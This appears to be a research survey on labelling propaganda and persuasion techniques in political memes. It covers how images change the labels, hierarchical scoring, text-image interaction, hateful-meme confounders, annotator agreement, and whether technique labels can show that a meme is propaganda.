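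The definitions stayed the same between 2021 and 2024, but the share of memes using each technique changed. Loaded language appeared in 52% of the 950 memes in the 2021 collection and 26% of the 10,000 in the 2024 collection. Transfer rose from 10% to 23%, and appeal to authority from 4% to 13%. People may have been posting different memes by then, or the companies' annotators may have read the definitions differently from the researchers. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone, but software trained on one collection will encounter a rather different mix of techniques in the other.

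The 2024 competition also had a simpler task with 2,250 English memes, in which systems had to decide whether a meme used any technique. The organisers named the two answers "propagandistic" and "non propagandistic". The labels still record techniques and not intent, so these names are best read as "at least one technique" and "none".

### What the image adds

Annotators labelled both the text and the whole meme, so Dimitrov and colleagues have two sets of labels for the same 10,000 English memes. Each set counts a technique at most once per meme.

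| Label | Text only | Whole meme | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | 2,838 | 5,159 | 2,321 |
| Transfer | not allowed | 2,286 | 2,286 |
| Appeal to (strong) emotions | not allowed | 537 | 537 |
| Flag-waving | 834 | 1,179 | 345 |
| Glittering generalities | 703 | 991 | 288 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 527 | 643 | 116 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | 94 | 170 | 76 |
| Name calling or labelling | 2,284 | 2,294 | 10 |
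| Loaded language | 2,636 | 2,644 | 8 |
| The other 13 techniques | 6,713 | 7,149 | 436 |
| All 22 | 16,629 | 23,052 | 6,423 |

The average meme has 1.7 labels for its text and 2.3 once the annotators have seen the picture. The first three rows account for 80% of the increase. Two of them, Transfer and appeal to (strong) emotions, account for 44%, but their counts could only go up because the rules didn't allow annotators to use these labels for the text. Among the 20 techniques that annotators could use both times, the number of labels rose by 22%, and smears account for nearly two thirds of that rise.

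The image matters so much for smears because it often shows whom the text is about. Dimitrov and colleagues give the example of a meme that attacks the American congresswoman Ilhan Omar. In its text, one speaker says they hate Donald Trump and another replies that most terrorists do. Without the image, annotators found loaded language in "hate" and name calling in "terrorist". With the image, they added smears, because it shows that the first speaker is Omar and the exchange is therefore an attack on a particular person. They also added reductio ad Hitlerum, because the meme discredits dislike of Trump by associating it with terrorists.

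Some of the added labels could still be techniques that annotators had overlooked in the text. When the expert compared finished memes with a fresh set of labels, Bassi and colleagues counted 1,102 labels that the annotators had missed, 706 that they had wrongly assigned, and 193 cases where they had picked the wrong technique for the right passage. Annotators kept missing loaded language and name calling throughout the project. If they had used their second look to fix these omissions, those two labels should have risen noticeably, but they rose by only 8 and 10 in 10,000 memes. Late corrections to the text therefore probably explain little of the much larger rise in smears. The web page *Annotation of Persuasion Techniques on Memes* offers the labels that individual annotators chose, which would allow a more direct test.

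Judging by the same two numbers, the companies' annotators seem to have treated name calling as verbal. The written rules also allow the label for images, and a clown's nose pasted onto a politician's face would seem to qualify. In 2021, the number of memes the researchers labelled as name calling rose from 300 to 347 when they added the image, so they were readier than the companies' annotators either to apply the label to images or to find name calling once they could see the target. The measured contribution of the image therefore depends partly on the annotators' habits.

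Comparisons with 2021 need some care. Dimitrov and colleagues reported a total of 2,119 for the text and 2,488 for whole memes, but the 2,119 counts spans, so a meme with three insults contributes three. The competition paper counts each technique once per meme and gives a total of 1,642 for the text, which is the figure to compare with 2,488.

The image added even more in two of the other languages. In Bulgarian, annotators found smears in the text of 41 of 436 memes, but in 320 when they considered the text and image together. In Macedonian, the figures were 25 and 220 out of 259. Annotators of the 120 Arabic memes never used the labels Transfer or Appeal to (Strong) Emotions. The set is small, so this may reflect the groups the memes came from, or the Arabic annotators may have understood the image-only labels differently.

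### A hierarchy of techniques

With 22 labels, some mistakes are worse than others. A system that takes a red herring for a straw man has at least noticed a distraction. For the 2024 competition, Dimitrov and colleagues therefore arranged the techniques in a hierarchy, with the three classical means of persuasion at the top:

- Ethos concerns the character and credibility of people. It has one subgroup, ad hominem, for attacks on a person.
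- Pathos concerns the audience's emotions and has no subgroups.
- Logos concerns argument. It divides into justification and reasoning, and reasoning divides again into distraction and simplification.

Justification, distraction and simplification are also among the six groups in the 2023 news list. The meme list has no separate groups for wording or calls to action, which the news list does have.

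A technique can belong to more than one group. Laken (2024), in *Fralak at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, shows this with the text "Visit Russia before Russia visits you", which has three labels. Repetition is directly under logos. The black-and-white fallacy is three levels down, under logos, reasoning and simplification. Laken shortens the third label to "appeal", which evidently means appeal to fear. It comes under both justification and pathos, since a threat can serve as a reason and frighten people.

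The organisers scored systems with hierarchical F1, a version of F1 that gives part credit for answers in the right area. To calculate it, they add to the correct label every group above it, and do the same for the system's answer. They then compare the two sets:

hierarchical precision = items in both sets / items in the system's set

hierarchical recall = items in both sets / items in the correct set

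Hierarchical F1 is the harmonic mean of hierarchical precision and recall. Suppose the correct label is red herring, which belongs to distraction. Its set is {red herring, distraction, reasoning, logos}, which omits the top of the hierarchy because all techniques share it. If the system answers black-and-white fallacy, that label's set is {black-and-white fallacy, simplification, reasoning, logos}. The sets share two of their four items, so precision and recall are both 2/4 and hierarchical F1 is 0.50, while ordinary F1 would be 0.

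A system may also name a group when it is unsure of the technique. These are the scores for several answers when red herring is correct:

| System's answer | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red herring | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Distraction | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Logos | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| Ad hominem | 0/2 | 0/4 | 0.00 |

The organisers mention part credit only for choosing a group above the correct technique, but their formula also gives part credit for a wrong technique in the same group as the correct one. A system scores higher for wrongly answering black-and-white fallacy (0.50) than for correctly but cautiously answering with the group logos (0.40). The cautious answer would be more useful to a reader who wants to know what is wrong with a meme, since a false choice and an irrelevant remark call for different replies.

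If a meme has several labels, the metric combines their sets and counts each group once. The Russia meme's three labels and their groups form a set of eight items. If a system predicts black-and-white fallacy and red herring, its set has six items. The two sets share four items, so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/8 and hierarchical F1 is 0.57. Ordinary F1 would be 0.40, because one of the system's two predictions is right and it found one of the three techniques.

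Labels deeper in the hierarchy also carry more weight. Red herring belongs to three groups and repetition to only one, so a system that finds no techniques in a meme misses more items if the meme contains a red herring than if it contains repetition. This difference reflects the shape of the hierarchy, not how much either technique matters.

The organisers' simplest baseline shows how much partial credit can raise a score. Like the 2021 baseline, it assigns the label "smears" to every meme. Since 52% of the English memes have that label, its ordinary precision should be about 0.52 if the test memes resemble the rest. Its hierarchical precision was 0.688, because many memes without smears contain another technique from the same part of the hierarchy. The 2021 competition used ordinary micro-F1, so a higher score in 2024 does not by itself mean that a system recognised techniques better.

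## How do text and image manipulate together, and what does a label record of it?

A meme can have a meaning that neither its words nor its picture has alone. "Rhetoric of the Image" (1964), an essay by the French critic Roland Barthes, gave an early account of how words and pictures combine. Most pictures have several possible meanings, and a caption can steer the reader towards one of them, which Barthes called anchorage. Words can also supply something the picture lacks, which he called relay. A speech balloon does this in a comic strip, where the reader needs both words and picture to follow the story.

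Anchorage is an obvious tool for propagandists. A photograph of people waiting at a border could be captioned "Families wait for food" or "They are coming for your town." The second caption turns the photograph into an appeal to fear. Barthes thought a society's morality and ideology enter pictures mainly through anchorage.

Anchorage and relay both describe what words do to a picture. In an ironic meme, the picture also changes the meaning of the words, as when a photograph of a sleeping minister turns praise for a "tireless leader" into mockery. Kruk and colleagues (2019) sorted about 1,300 Instagram posts by whether caption and image mean much the same thing (parallel), add to each other (additive) or convey opposing meanings (divergent). Irony is usually divergent. Hessel and Lee (2020), who reused these posts in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that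 some theorists describe the combination of text and image as multiplication instead of addition. They cite a 1979 experiment in which Jones, Fine and Brust concluded that picture and caption combine in this way to affect how funny people find a cartoon.

### Can a picture argue?

Many technique labels, such as straw man and black-and-white fallacy, name faulty arguments. They apply to a picture only if a picture can be part of an argument, and scholars of rhetoric disagree about whether it can. David Birdsell and Leo Groarke argued that it can in "Toward a Theory of Visual Argument" (1996). One of their examples is an American anti-smoking poster with a hooked fish and the words "don't you get hooked!" They read it as an argument that people should not start smoking because smoking traps them. They answered the objection that pictures are too vague to make a claim by arguing that words are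 often vague too. Readers work out the meaning of both from context, including the words and images nearby and what they know of their own visual culture.

David Fleming disagreed in "Can Pictures Be Arguments?" (1996). In his view, an argument needs a claim and separate support for it, but a picture has no clear division between the two, and people can't contradict a picture the way they can contradict a statement. He accepted that a picture can support a claim made in words. The philosopher J. Anthony Blair took a position in between. He held that visual arguments exist, but that many images persuade without giving reasons.

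Most memes have words, so even Fleming could accept that a meme is an argument when its caption states a claim and its photograph is the evidence. Ironic memes are harder because the reader has to supply the unstated claim, such as "this minister is lazy", and two annotators who word it differently may choose different labels. Annotators do find arguments in the combination of text and image. When Dimitrov and colleagues labelled their 950 memes, they marked 24 straw men in the text, but 40 memes had that label once the annotators had seen the images. Whataboutism rose from 54 to 67. If annotators wrote down the argument they had in mind, others could check whether the fallacy was in the meme or in the annotator's paraphrase.

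### A two-by-two example

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a mayor in front of either a repaired bridge or a flooded street. The caption is either "The mayor on Tuesday" or "He looks after our city."

| Caption | Repaired bridge | Flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor on Tuesday" | Plain report | Plain report |
| "He looks after our city" | Praise | Smear, through irony |

With the neutral caption, the flood isn't an accusation against the mayor, since he may have come to help. Readers see that the praise in the other caption can't be sincere, so they take it as a charge of neglect.

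Now suppose that a system scores the caption and the photograph separately and adds the results. Hessel and Lee call such a system additive:

score = T(caption) + V(photograph)

The correct score is 1 for the smear and 0 for the other three memes. No choice of T and V produces these four numbers. In an additive system, replacing the bridge with the flood changes the score by the same amount under either caption. Here it should change the score by 0 under the neutral caption and by 1 under the praise. The system needs a third term, which depends on the pair:

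score = T(caption) + V(photograph) + I(caption, photograph)

This is the interaction term, I. The scores are correct if I is 1 for the praise with the flood and 0 for every other pair, and T and V are always 0. *MultiViz* (2022), a toolkit for inspecting systems that combine several kinds of input, uses the same three-part formula. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022) is a meme classifier with an explicit matrix of interactions between text and image.

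A detector doesn't need exact scores, however. It only needs the smear to land above some cut-off and the other memes below it, and a sum can manage that. Hessel and Lee's method for finding the closest additive scores gives these values:

| Caption | Repaired bridge | Flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor on Tuesday" | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| "He looks after our city" | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the system flags only the smear, because praise and floods each raise the score somewhat, whatever they appear with.

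This stops working if the neutral caption becomes "He neglects our city" and the system has to decide whether a meme is ironic. Praise with the bridge and blame with the flood are sincere. Praise with the flood is ironic, and so is blame with the bridge, which mocks the mayor's critics. The sincere pair and the ironic pair each contain both captions and both photographs once. An additive system therefore gives the two pairs the same total score, so it can't put both ironic memes above a cut-off and both sincere ones below it. The additive scores closest to the correct ones are 0.5 for all four memes, which doesn't distinguish the ironic memes from the sincere ones.

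Hessel and Lee show that with one yes-or-no feature in the text and one in the image, 16 rules are possible, and a sum of separate text and image scores can reproduce all of them except the irony pattern and its reverse. With three features in each, they sampled more than five million random rules and found none that a sum could reproduce perfectly. Real memes have many more features, but Hessel and Lee also found that removing the interaction term barely affected accuracy on most of the real collections they tried.

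### Swapping one part

For *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built a test around the same idea, creating 10,000 memes for software to classify as hateful or not. Hate speech, which they defined as an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, differs from propaganda, but the memes combine text and image in the same ways.

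Kiela and colleagues illustrate the test with a meme that is only mean, which puts the words "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme into a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns it into a statement of fact. Each altered version is a benign confounder, which they define as a minimal replacement of the image or the text that flips the label from hateful to non-hateful.

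To make the collection, the team started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and narrowed them down to about 46,000 candidate memes. Annotators looked for a stock photograph that would preserve each meme's meaning and rebuilt the meme around it. Other annotators rated the new memes for hatefulness. The team then looked for replacement images and texts that would make the hateful memes harmless. The annotators spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

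They discarded a meme if no stock photograph preserved its meaning. That probably removed many memes that depend on one famous picture or a recognisable person. For example, one meme in Dimitrov and colleagues' collection is an attack only because the reader recognises Ilhan Omar. We may therefore learn little from the test about such memes, which matter a good deal in politics.

Kiela and colleagues argued that a system would have to use both text and image to classify a hateful meme and both of its confounders correctly. A system that averaged separate text and image scores got 63.2% of its answers right, compared with 62.8% for one that used only the text and 84.7% for trained people. But the argument holds only if both confounders are present. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful through the combination of text and image, 20% are text confounders and 20% are image confounders,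 so there is an average of one confounder per hateful meme. *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis* (2023) matched 162 hateful memes in one part of the data with harmless versions, and most had a text confounder or an image confounder but not both. When a hateful meme and its only confounder share a photograph, a system can tell them apart from the words alone.

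Even a full set of three, the hateful meme and its two confounders, forms the same pattern as the first mayor table, so a model can label it correctly by adding separate scores for text and image and applying a cut-off. A stricter test would include memes where changing either the text or the image flips the label and changing both flips it back, as in the irony example.

Systems could also learn a shortcut from the confounders. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the hateful memes became harmless because the new text simply described the image. A system could therefore learn that plain descriptions are harmless without learning what made the original caption hateful. Later versions of the test are harder. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes 140 new confounders in the development data, which the organisers chose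 because VisualBERT had misclassified them. This removes shortcuts that worked for VisualBERT, but it also makes the definition of a difficult example depend partly on one model's weaknesses.

Other researchers have since made similar swaps. *Text or Image?* (2024) used 100 new confounders to test how models handle changes to the text or the image, for example by replacing one historical figure in the picture with another. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) assembled 9,895 memes from six existing collections and recorded whether the cue that would change each meme's label is in the text, the image or both, along with a reason. A language model screened the proposed cues before people reviewed them. The memes' labels concern harm, hate and sarcasm, but the same record would be useful for propaganda techniques. In the first mayor table, changing either the caption or the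 photograph removes the smear, so an annotator would enter "both".

### What a technique label leaves out

An annotator would label the meme of the mayor in front of the flood Smears. The same label would fit a portrait of the mayor with the caption "This man takes bribes", although there the caption alone makes the accusation. The two memes need different responses. A journalist can investigate the bribery claim. For the flood meme, it is more useful to ask when the photograph was taken and whether the mayor was responsible for the drains.

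When Dimitrov and colleagues labeled a technique in a meme's text, they marked the span where it appears. For the whole meme, they recorded only that a technique was present. They didn't mark a region of the image or state whether the technique needed both the text and the image.

The label also omits the target. A meme may show two politicians and smear only one of them, and a system that mistook the other for the target would still get a perfect score.

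Transfer loses the most information when reduced to a label, because the technique projects a quality of one thing onto another. One of Dimitrov and colleagues' examples combines two Republican politicians with a hammer and sickle and the colour red, to project the bad reputation of communism onto them. If the same politicians stood in front of an American flag, the label could again be Transfer, though the meme would be praising them. To know what the first meme does, a reader needs the source of the quality (communism), the recipient (the politicians) and whether the quality is good or bad. Other labels can help with the last of these. The first meme is also labelled Name calling, for words such as "traitors", which suggests an attack. But whether the quality is good or bad can depend on the audience. A photograph of a senator shaking hands with a foreign ruler may discredit the senator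 in one Facebook group and flatter the ruler in another.

### Schemes that record more

Several schemes fill one of these gaps. *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which systems had to identify the protected category that a hateful meme attacks and the type of attack. These labels record a target only if it is a group, such as a religion or a nationality, so they cannot record an individual, such as a mayor, as the target.

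Research on metaphor offers the closest model for annotating Transfer. Like Transfer, a metaphor has a source and a recipient, because it describes one thing in terms of another. Met-Meme, a collection that Xu and colleagues published in 2022, marks which memes contain metaphors and which two things each metaphor compares. An annotator could fill in the same two fields for the hammer and sickle. But not every case of Transfer is a metaphor. A candidate who stands next to a flag borrows its prestige without being compared to it.

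ImageArg, by Liu and colleagues (2022), separates the image's contribution to persuasion from that of the words, which technique labels don't do. Annotators judged how persuasive tweets about gun control were with and without their images. They also noted what kind of content each image had, such as statistics or a symbolic photograph, and whether it appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. But the ratings are annotators' opinions, and don't show that the tweets changed anyone's mind. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) adds that work of this kind doesn't examine the reasoning behind such judgments, so a system can predict the right answer without finding a coherent visual argument.

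Another approach is to examine what a model's answer depended on. In *UkrMeme*, Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026) labelled 200 Ukrainian wartime memes for persuasion techniques and tested models on the image, the text and both together. To identify the evidence behind an answer, they also compared tracing the model's calculation back to parts of the input with asking the model to name the important words. These methods could show which element mattered to the model, but a different element might sway a person.

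*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026), a set of questions about harmful memes, uses the broadest of these schemes. The scheme has ten dimensions, including the meme's overall intent, the background knowledge a reader needs and "analogical mapping", which has the form "X is Y". For the hammer-and-sickle meme, that could be "these Republicans are communists". "Target community" is less clear, because it covers both the intended audience and the group under attack, which are often on opposite sides in propaganda.

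De Giorgis and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, to extract the ten dimensions from 1,000 memes and write multiple-choice questions about them. When 14 people checked the questions about toxicity, they accepted both the question and its answer for only 307 memes. In a further sample from those 307, they accepted about three quarters of the questions on the text, the visible objects and the scene, but 40% of those on the target community and 32% of those on which part of the meme the viewer would identify with. These figures measure how well one fairly small model wrote questions, and people filling in the dimensions themselves might do better. The figures still suggest that the details that technique labels leave out are harder to extract automatically than what is plainly visible.

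Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, prompted models to work through a meme's content, infer its maker's intent, and then use that intent to identify the techniques. On 550 memes from the 2021 competition, this raised the micro-F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 49.2 to 59.2 and that of GPT-4o from 42.3 to 45.9. Newer models have since replaced both, and the size of the gain may be different for them. The gain also may not come from the inferred intent alone, because the prompt gave the models a fixed order of steps and some specialised vocabulary.

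Nobody checked whether the inferred intents were right, because the reference labels cover only techniques. If one model attributed the flood meme to a rival's campaign and another attributed it to an angry resident, both would get full credit for answering "Smears".

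## Do people agree on the labels, and does a label show that something is propaganda?

Two people who label the same article or meme independently often disagree about its techniques. Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement on their 2019 news corpus with gamma, counting both the span of text and the technique. One pair of annotators scored 0.24 and the other 0.28. After each pair reviewed its labels with a consolidator, the scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.74.

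The lower figures measure agreement between two annotators, while the higher ones measure each annotator's agreement with the final labels, which that annotator had helped to decide. *When Agents Persuade* nevertheless describes the difference as a rise in agreement.

For the 950 memes of 2021, Dimitrov and colleagues reported only how well each annotator agreed with the final labels. The three annotators had alphas of 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, an average of 0.77. An invented example shows why this method gives higher figures than comparing annotators with each other. If a batch of memes contains ten techniques, Anna might find the first six and Ben the last six. They discuss the memes and accept all ten. Each of them now matches the final list on six techniques, although they matched each other on only two. In the news corpus, the first pair of annotators also scored lower with each other (0.24)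 than with the final labels (0.54 and 0.72).

When the annotators labelled the whole meme, they could also see the agreed text labels, which probably brought their choices closer to the final ones. The average of 0.77 is therefore a poor measure of how often two people would independently choose the same techniques for a meme.

Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, compared independent labels from about 40 annotators, who applied the 23-technique list to 1,612 articles in six languages. The annotators' agreement (alpha) was 0.342, well below the recommended minimum of 0.667. Two experienced annotators who also settled other people's disagreements reached 0.588, so experience seems to help, but this was still below the minimum.

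### Two hundred Ukrainian memes

UkrMeme provides independent figures on agreement for memes. In early 2026, Andrushko and colleagues collected 200 wartime memes from public sources, including Telegram channels and the SUCHO Meme Wall, an online meme collection. Two trained native speakers separately labelled every meme, using the 22 techniques from 2021 and an extra "No Propaganda" label. A third person settled the disagreements. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.406, measured with a version of alpha that gives partial credit when their sets of labels overlap.

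The annotators agreed most on "No Propaganda", with a kappa of 0.776. No technique had a kappa above 0.511. They usually agreed on whether a meme used any technique, but often disagreed on which one.

Two studies of text measured agreement on some of the same labels. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) counted how often two annotators who had marked the same passage in the six-language news collection disagreed about its label. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) used a version of gamma to measure agreement between two experts who marked 20 kinds of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts.

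| Label | Ukrainian memes (kappa) | News (same label for the same passage) | Italian posts (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | 0.511 | – | – |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.506 | 91% | – |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.415 | 79% | – |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.409 | 63% | 0.53 |
| Glittering generalities | 0.394 | – | – |
| Flag-waving | 0.358 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Name calling or labelling | 0.338 | 92% | 0.56 |
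| Appeal to (strong) emotions | 0.305 | – | – |
| Transfer | 0.279 | – | – |
| Loaded language | 0.149 | 96% | 0.44 |
| Doubt | – | 57% | 0.71 |
| Slogans | – | 80% | 0.71 |
| Red herring | – | 50% | 0.44 |

The two labels that Dimitrov and colleagues reserved for images, appeal to (strong) emotions and Transfer, have some of the lowest agreement scores in the first column. Many pictures from a war stir strong feelings, so annotators have to decide how strong the emotion must be for the first label to apply. For Transfer, they have to decide whether a picture projects a quality from one thing onto another or merely shows the two together. But with only 200 memes and two annotators, the gap between Transfer at 0.279 and name calling at 0.338 could easily be due to chance.

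The columns use different measures, so only the order of the labels within each column is worth comparing. Loaded language ranks last for the Ukrainian memes and first for news. Doubt is one of the most reliable labels for the Italian posts and one of the least reliable for news. A label's difficulty evidently depends on the guidelines, annotators and material as well as the technique.

Smears has the highest kappa of any technique in UkrMeme, perhaps because its definition is broad. Two people who interpret a meme's argument differently can still agree that it attacks someone. Researchers could raise agreement by using broader labels, but readers would learn less from them about how a meme works.

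### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree because one of them overlooks a technique. This was the main problem in the 2019 news corpus. Agreement there was 0.30 and 0.34 on spans alone, only slightly higher than on spans and techniques together, so disagreement about which label to use mattered much less. Dimitrov and colleagues give the same explanation for disagreements about their memes.

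Oversight doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. Of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had marked, the news team kept 5,921 (53%) in the final version. For the other 47%, the team agreed with the annotator who had left the passage unmarked. The team kept 70% of one annotator's solo marks and 31% of another's.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that annotators often confused loaded language with name calling, and doubt with questioning the reputation, because the definitions are so similar. Vague definitions also cause disagreement. The 2023 definition of repetition covers two quite different things, so more practice would not fix the disagreement about it. The half of the annotators with the best overall agreement disagreed about repetition in 67% of cases, compared with 44% for all annotators.

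Stefanovitch and Piskorski blame most of the disagreement on annotators who did not follow the 60-page guidelines. Some media analysts relied on background knowledge, which the guidelines prohibited, or treated the task as fact-checking. Others took the word "simplification" literally and marked anything that seemed too simple, instead of the patterns of argument that the guidelines describe. Cultural differences mattered mainly for loaded language and name calling. Stefanovitch and Piskorski base this explanation on regular meetings with the annotators, not on an experiment, but it suggests that better training could reduce the disagreement.

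Kappa is also lower when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators label 200 memes and disagree about a technique in 12 of them, so they match on 94%. If each assigned the label to 100 memes, kappa is 0.88. If each assigned it to only 8, kappa is 0.22, because they would match on about 92% of the memes by chance. Andrushko and colleagues attribute the low kappa for loaded language to this effect rather than to poor annotation.

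That is only partly reassuring, because in the second case the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 14 memes that at least one of them had given the label. Someone looking for examples of the technique could not rely on either annotator. Kappa is also unstable for rare labels. Andrushko and colleagues calculated it for any label that at least one annotator had used five times, and with so few cases, a single changed decision can change kappa a lot.

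### Disagreement as information

Some disagreements remain after people have corrected their oversights. In Ramponi and colleagues' study, two experts labeled the Italian posts in five rounds. After each round, they discussed every difference and corrected slips, but kept their own labels where both readings seemed reasonable. Even after discussion, agreement on spans (gamma) stayed between 0.6 and 0.7. The experts found it harder to reach consensus in the fifth round than in the fourth, perhaps because they understood the fallacies better by then.

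Their least reliable label, at 0.34, was cherry picking, which means choosing evidence for one side and ignoring the rest. Cherry picking is close to card stacking, so its low score supports the decision to leave card stacking off the 2019 list.

Writers and readers can also disagree about which label fits. For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a collection of comments on news articles, workers wrote comments that each contained an assigned fallacy, and annotators sometimes found a different one. The assigned fallacy can serve as a reference label, but a reader who sees a straw man where the writer intended a red herring isn't necessarily wrong. For propaganda, the reader's interpretation may matter more than the writer's intention, because it affects what the reader comes to believe.

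Most projects make annotators settle on one answer. Ramponi and colleagues instead keep both experts' labels, treat them as equally valid, and score systems against both. *MAFALDA* (2023), another collection of fallacies, also accepts several correct labels for the same passage. This suits memes that leave the reader to supply the argument. If one person sees a photograph of a sleeping minister as a smear and another sees it as casting doubt on the minister's competence, the data can record both readings.

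Telling a reasonable alternative label from an error takes a lot of discussion. The Italian project needed about 380 hours of work, or 16 minutes per post. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, since two annotators can make the same mistake. Bassi and colleagues had an expert check the labels on memes and found that agreement alone was a poor guide to which were correct.

### Suggestions from a language model

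Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, tested whether a language model could help people label propaganda techniques. First, three people working without the model chose the most important of 14 techniques in each of 355 tweets that an earlier project had classed as Russian propaganda. Alpha was 0.12, and all three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets. They disagreed partly because many of the tweets used several techniques, so people who had spotted the same ones could still rank them differently.

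In a second round, the model Llama 3.3 marked passages in the tweets and suggested a technique for each before the annotators began. Alpha rose to 0.59, and all three annotators agreed on 47.9% of the tweets. The average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41.

The tweets and the annotators had changed as well as the model. The researchers picked the tweets for the second round so that the techniques the model had found were more evenly represented. They also replaced the most experienced annotator with a newcomer, and the other two annotators had already practised.

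A more serious problem is that all three annotators saw the same suggestions. People who follow the same advice will agree whether or not the advice is good. Sahitaj and colleagues hid the model's choice for the tweet as a whole, but annotators could often have guessed it. In tweets with at least three marked passages, that choice matched the label on the first passage 77% of the time. The annotators' majority choice agreed with the hidden one at a kappa of 0.84. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too heavily on a model. They could have measured this by deliberately including some wrong suggestions and counting how often annotators followed them.

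### From technique to propaganda

Experts can agree well on whether an article is propaganda. For *When Agents Persuade*, three experts judged 500 whole news articles and reached a kappa of 0.86. This is surprising because ordinary annotators in the 2019 tests had excused propaganda they agreed with. The experts' task may have been fairly easy, since the articles came from a collection that contrasts propagandistic outlets with reliable ones. Experts with similar views could also share a bias that a high kappa would not reveal.

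Even if annotators agreed perfectly about techniques, they would still need to know the maker's intent to call a meme propaganda. For this reason, Dimitrov and colleagues did not label memes as propaganda. In UkrMeme, Andrushko and colleagues use the techniques to study memes they regard as "grassroots resilience", meaning humour that helps people cope with the war and keep up their morale. The text of one meme announces a monument to "Vladimir Lenin founding Ukraine", made of "bronze, granite, Alzheimer's", apparently to mock Vladimir Putin's claim that Lenin created Ukraine. The meme is labelled with smears and loaded language, and a Russian government poster ridiculing Ukraine's president could receive the same two labels.

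Andrushko and colleagues therefore warn against using automatic detectors for censorship. They add that a list of techniques taken from propaganda research may miss some of what ordinary people do with memes. Their label "No Propaganda" is as misleading as the names of the answers in the 2024 competition.

But calling a meme "grassroots" is also a judgement about intent. We can see from a Telegram channel where a meme circulated, but not who made it or why. Under a broad definition of propaganda, a meme posted to raise national morale might also qualify, as John Ford's film about the Battle of Midway did. So two people could agree on every technique in a Ukrainian meme and still disagree about whether it is propaganda.

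### Techniques in ordinary news and campaigns

Techniques are common in material that most people would not call propaganda. The annotators of the six-language news collection, which covers both mainstream and alternative outlets, marked more than 37,000 passages, about 23 per article. *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (2024) gives separate averages by genre, using software to identify the genres and the techniques. Reporting had 2.3 techniques per article, opinion pieces had 3.4, and articles in a satirical style had 4.6, although none of the articles was meant to be funny.

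Real satire is a hard case because it exaggerates and ridicules on purpose. Piskorski and colleagues define it as factually incorrect writing that aims to ridicule or expose bad behaviour rather than deceive, so applying their definition also requires knowing the intent. In *ArPoMeme*, Zaghouani, Attia and colleagues (2026) labelled about 7,300 Arabic political memes for hostility and calls to action instead of propaganda techniques. Memes from satirical and Islamist pages scored highest on both. A detector that responds to hostile language would probably flag many of the satirical memes.

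Election advertising is meant to persuade, but much of its wording is neutral. In *Spotting Persuasion*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected 56,958 paid Facebook advertisements from Australia's 2022 federal election and labelled a sample of 658 sentences, judging 368 persuasive and 290 (44%) neutral. Four annotators who labelled some of the same sentences reached a kappa of 0.86, but their task was easier than choosing among 22 techniques.

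### Signs of propaganda or of heated style?

The best argument for the labels is that propaganda seems to use more techniques on average. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared articles from five propaganda outlets, all founded after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, with established newspapers' coverage of the war. Software that looked for the 23 techniques found more of them in the propaganda, especially loaded language, repetition, exaggeration and appeal to prejudice. The two groups covered similar topics, so subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference. Adding information about genre, topic and techniques also helped a simple text classifier tell the groups apart more accurately.

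But genre could explain much of the difference. The software classed more than 90% of the propaganda articles as opinion or satire-like, and the share of straight reporting was more than six times as high among the newspaper articles. In the French collection, opinion pieces also contain more techniques than reporting, so the labels may reflect the heated style of opinion writing. A fairer test would compare propagandistic opinion pieces with opinion pieces from ordinary newspapers.

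But comparing only articles of the same genre could remove part of a real difference, because software may class an article as opinion based on its loaded language. Faye and colleagues also point out that propaganda tends to blur the line between factual reports and opinion. If an outlet presents opinion as news to persuade readers, its choice of genre is part of the propaganda.

A difference in averages is also weak evidence about a single item. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles are propaganda, and that 80% of these use at least three techniques, compared with 30% of the others. An editor who flags every article with three or more techniques will flag 40 propaganda articles and 285 others, so only about 12% of the flagged articles will be propaganda. The editor could use the flags to choose which articles to read first, but would still have to judge whether each one is propaganda.

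Memes are probably harder to separate than news articles, because few political memes resemble straight reporting. Neither of the main meme studies can show whether propaganda memes use more techniques than other political memes. Andrushko and colleagues did not collect a matching set of memes from a known propaganda campaign, and Dimitrov and colleagues kept no information about the people who posted theirs.

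## How well do automatic systems find the techniques, and do they use the image?

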